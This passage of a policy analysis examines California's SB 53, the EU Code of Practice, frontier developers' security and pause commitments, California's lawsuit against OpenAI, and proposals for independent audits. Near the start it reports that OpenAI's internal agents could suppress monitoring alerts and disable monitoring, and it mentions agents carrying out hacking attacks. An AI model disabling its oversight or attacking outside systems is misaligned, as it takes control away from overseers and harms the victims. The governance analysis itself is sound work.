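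One allegation comes closer to the act's definition of an incident. Bonta noted that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents did this by deceiving the company, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, the state could argue that the act required OpenAI to report it.

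Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, the Attorney General may find it hard to check a company's compliance with SB 53 even with a subpoena.

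The suit has two legal grounds. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share. The nuisance claim looks harder to win, because the best-known victim is a single company. Bonta argues that the danger extends to any computer or network connected to the internet, and cites similar attacks by OpenAI's agents on other organisations.

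He wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. He also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to "single out" the company for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Pusateri told Boone that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of obstruction. Other laboratories may have the same problem,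 but that is a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

SB 53 is not one of the two grounds on the front page of the complaint, and Bonta's introduction does not mention it. He could still rely on it, because plaintiffs often use the ban on "unlawful" practices to base a claim on a breach of another statute. The allegations about internal policies and misleading assurances resemble two of SB 53's prohibitions. But Bonta would have to show that OpenAI broke its published framework, rather than some other internal policy, or that its statements concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

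The older laws avoid that problem and allow a court to order changes, which SB 53's penalty section does not. But their fines may be smaller. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted a violation for each customer OpenAI had misled.

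## Do these laws make companies keep their commitments?

In 2023, two years before the Code and SB 53 existed, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights.

### The record before the laws

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 signatories had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the material each company had published up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Three indicators covered the security of model weights: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

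The 16 companies scored 53% on average across all eight commitments but only 17% on model weight security, or eight of a possible 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned those eight points between them. The other 11 companies, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure rather than security, so a company with excellent defences would score zero if it published nothing about them. Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may keep quiet for security reasons. Some signatories also had few weights to protect because they mostly don't develop models. The public could not tell whether most companies had kept this promise, and the White House had set up no way to find out, but the study doesn't show that companies broke it.

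### A company that can't keep its promise

Suppose a company with annual turnover of $20 billion has signed the Code and is a large frontier developer under SB 53. In its published framework, it promises that any model able to help design biological weapons will be protected against state-backed thieves. Six weeks before launch, tests show that a new model has this ability. The security team reports that the company's defences would stop a criminal gang but probably not an intelligence service.

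The company could keep its promise, which would satisfy both laws. But nobody can install defences at roughly SL4 in six weeks, so it would also have to delay the launch.

**Delaying the launch** would cost revenue and might not bring the company into compliance. The weights are already on its servers, where a thief can take them as easily before launch as after. If the company's security promise applies as soon as a model has the dangerous ability, the company is breaking its framework, and therefore SB 53, however long it waits. If the promise applies only from launch, a delay would make the company compliant in California, but the weights would be no harder to steal. In Europe, the Code covers the model throughout development, but the Commission may not be able to fine the company before release.

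The easiest choice is to **rewrite the commitment**. In California, the company could delete the reference to state-backed thieves, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and launch on schedule. It would still be liable for any days on which it fell short of the old text, but the Attorney General would have to find out about them. In Europe, the company would have to send the new framework to the AI Office, which could object that the Security Goal was now too weak. The old framework would be good evidence against the company, which would struggle to deny that it expected state-backed thieves after planning for them.

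The company could also launch without disclosing that its security falls short, though its security team would know. This would be hard because both laws require a document at launch. The Model Report for the AI Office must explain how the company's security meets its goal, so the company would have to admit the gap or mislead the regulator. California's transparency report can be much vaguer, but if the company claimed in it to be following its framework, it would risk a second violation for making a misleading statement.

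The maximum EU fine for this company is $600 million, or about 11 days of turnover. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about 26 minutes of turnover. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, allows $3 million for repeat violations, which is about 80 minutes of turnover.

If the launch would bring in $25 million a week, a six-month delay would cost $650 million. If the company put its chance of receiving the maximum fine at 10%, its expected fine would be $60 million in Europe and $100,000 for a single violation in California. A company that cared only about money would not wait six months to avoid either fine, though it could justify spending a good deal on better security to avoid the European one. Beyond fines, the Commission can take a model off the market, and a public lawsuit can drive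 customers away.

Raising California's maximum fine would do little to change this company's decision, because the company can avoid most of the risk by rewriting its promise. A larger fine would give it more reason to do that.

### The case that the laws bind

Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, argued in the July 2025 press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that giving companies' voluntary commitments legal force would create a level playing field. Without such a law, a company that spends heavily to keep its promise is at a disadvantage to a competitor that quietly breaks the same one. SB 53 makes breaking the promise riskier, but it does nothing about a competitor that promised less.

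Legal force also makes it easier to see when a company weakens its commitments. A large frontier developer that drops a significant promise must now publish the new text and a reason. Outsiders can also compare a company's behaviour with its public framework, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI. The gain is smaller for companies that already announced their changes, as Anthropic did before SB 53.

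Staff can also report a broken commitment, with some protection from dismissal. SB 53 gives a legal right to speak to employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and they may need it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and reported that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The index's reviewers thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not lived up to their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic.

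*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 on different grounds. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check what they say. On this view, even a disappointing framework is useful because it shows legislators what companies won't promise unless required to.

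That is a reasonable defence of SB 53 as a first step, as Ziosi calls it, but a weaker defence of the law as protection against theft, which could happen before any further steps are taken. The report also concedes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic, so the report is not disinterested.

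### The case that they invite weaker promises

SB 53 holds a company to commitments it writes itself, and vague ones are harder to enforce. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise "appropriate" security, even if its engineers intended to reach SL4.

If this effect were strong, companies should have weakened their promises mainly as the laws approached or took effect. The dates give only partial support:

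| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's revised framework says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the range of insiders its security must stop |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
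| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind issues the current version of its framework |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine |

Anthropic's May 2025 policy change is the clearest case of a company weakening a promise to protect its models from theft. The change affected the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for models that could seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard already exempted Anthropic from defending against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic extended the exemption to all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders whom a state had compromised, and called this a "minor revision" to a footnote. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard.

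The timing suggests that Anthropic found the original promise too difficult or too expensive to keep by launch day, much like the example above. SB 53 can't have been the main cause, because the bill did not yet contain its rules on frameworks. Lawyers may have had the AI Act in mind, since it was already law and its duties would take effect in less than three months.

If Anthropic made the same edit today, it could argue in California that a minor revision is not a "material modification" and so needs no published justification. That argument would be weak, because compromised insiders are one of the main ways a state could steal a model. The edit would be harder to defend in Europe, where the Code's minimum list of attackers includes insiders, among them industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. A signatory therefore can't simply leave the insiders who are hardest to stop out of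 its Security Goal.

The February 2026 rewrite came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, so the timing fits the theory better. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy added a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, but dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Future of Life Institute reviewers described the replacement as a commitment to consider pausing, with conditions that depend on competitors.

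Anthropic's main explanation is that it doesn't want to stop while less careful competitors carry on. This is a serious argument, but any company can use it to justify almost any retreat, and outsiders can't easily test it. Fear of SB 53 explains less, because Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate compliance framework. It could have kept an ambitious policy and put only modest promises in that framework, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements would still cover much of the ambitious policy.

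*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, narrowly sided with Anthropic. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but warned that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An honest promise of SL3 is better than a false promise of SL4, which governments and customers may rely on, but keeping the original promise would have been better than either.

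By the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause when their models approached certain danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of its reviewers complained that all the developers now excused themselves from applying their commitments strictly if competitors did not adopt similar practices. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns. That is a reason to discount the institute's grades somewhat, but anyone can check the changes in wording by comparing versions of the companies' policies.

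The finding concerns pausing, and it doesn't establish that these companies made their weights easier to steal. But a security promise depends on a pledge to pause, because without one, a company that can't meet its own security standard in time can keep training and launch anyway.

The companies' explanations point mostly to competition. OpenAI's clause openly mentions competitors, and the company said it would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Google DeepMind's clause about matching the rest of the industry also suggests competition. Meta's reasons are less clear. Its framework became more detailed while its pause commitment became weaker. This is roughly what one would expect if lawyers were preparing a document for regulators, but competition would explain the weaker commitment just as well.

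So the laws probably did not start the retreat, though they may have encouraged it. They do seem to have led companies to write more. Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could impose fines, so the index can't show how companies responded once they faced the largest penalties.

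Competitor clauses also work differently under the two laws. In California, a company that lowers its security under such a clause is still following its framework, so the clause lets it legally avoid its commitment. In Europe, the Code often expects security that is at least state of the art. If one company can protect its weights well, the others can't lower that standard by agreeing to protect theirs badly.

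### Can anyone outside check?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The paper was written before the law took effect, and events in 2026 have largely supported it. A watchdog made the first public accusation, and California sued OpenAI only after a break-in that the victim had detected and disclosed. Theft is even harder to detect from outside, because copying leaves the original in place.

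*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors, since companies can't safely publish every detail of their defences. An auditor would see confidential records, interview staff and inspect systems, then check the company's claims against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. An audit would cover four areas, including protection against model theft. The public would get a summary, while the board and, in some cases, a regulator would get the full report.

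The proposal has four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues describe the first as the peak of current practice, though auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second level, where auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

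For the company in the example, even a second-level audit would be valuable. The auditors could count the layers of defence, look for unregistered copies of the weights and report that the company had not done what it promised. They could not say with confidence whether the defences would stop an intelligence service, because RAND's experts disagreed about that. A spy could also try to recruit an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only on site, to a few members of the team, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

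Companies may also choose lenient auditors if they pay for the audits themselves. The proposal therefore includes standard contract terms, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to supervise the auditors. These measures will take time to set up. Anthropic already provides for outside review of its risk reports, but the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

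California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53, but Illinois has since included one in SB 315. Albergotti (September 2026) reported in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that California had passed a measure on "Independent Verification Organizations", which could test frontier models before release. Such tests may show a lot about what a model can do but very little about who can copy its weights, unless the organisations also inspect the company.

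An audit also can't raise a standard the company has set too low. If the company in the example rewrote its promise, an honest auditor would have to confirm that it was meeting the new one.

### Cost, overlapping laws and the pace of AI

Some critics think laws like these do more harm than good. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, called a patchwork of regulation "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wanted a single federal law to replace state rules. A developer that has to describe the same security programme differently for several governments may well spend engineers' time on paperwork.

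The American states have so far kept their differences fairly small. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it closely with SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explained that the laws of California, New York and Illinois also let developers meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. Illinois's audits add a real burden, but they also provide the checking that SB 53 lacks. For the largest developers, most of the cost is for the security itself, which they had already promised to provide.

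When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The claim that it goes beyond the Act has some substance on security, because the Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, while the Code adds a minimum list of attackers to defend against and dozens of safeguards. The claim about legal uncertainty is less convincing, because Meta must still provide adequate cybersecurity under the Act and now has no agreed description of what that means.

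Albergotti argued that even laws passed quickly become outdated almost at once. This is a strong objection to fixed technical rules, since a list of required safeguards from 2023 would look odd today. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) was more favourable, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

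SB 53 contains almost no security rules that could become outdated. Companies can update their defences without waiting for legislators, but they can weaken their commitments just as quickly. The Code partly avoids this trade-off by setting a minimum range of attackers that companies must defend against while letting them replace individual safeguards. It will still need revision, because a team of ten professionals with €1 million may be able to do far more with next year's AI models than the drafters had in mind.
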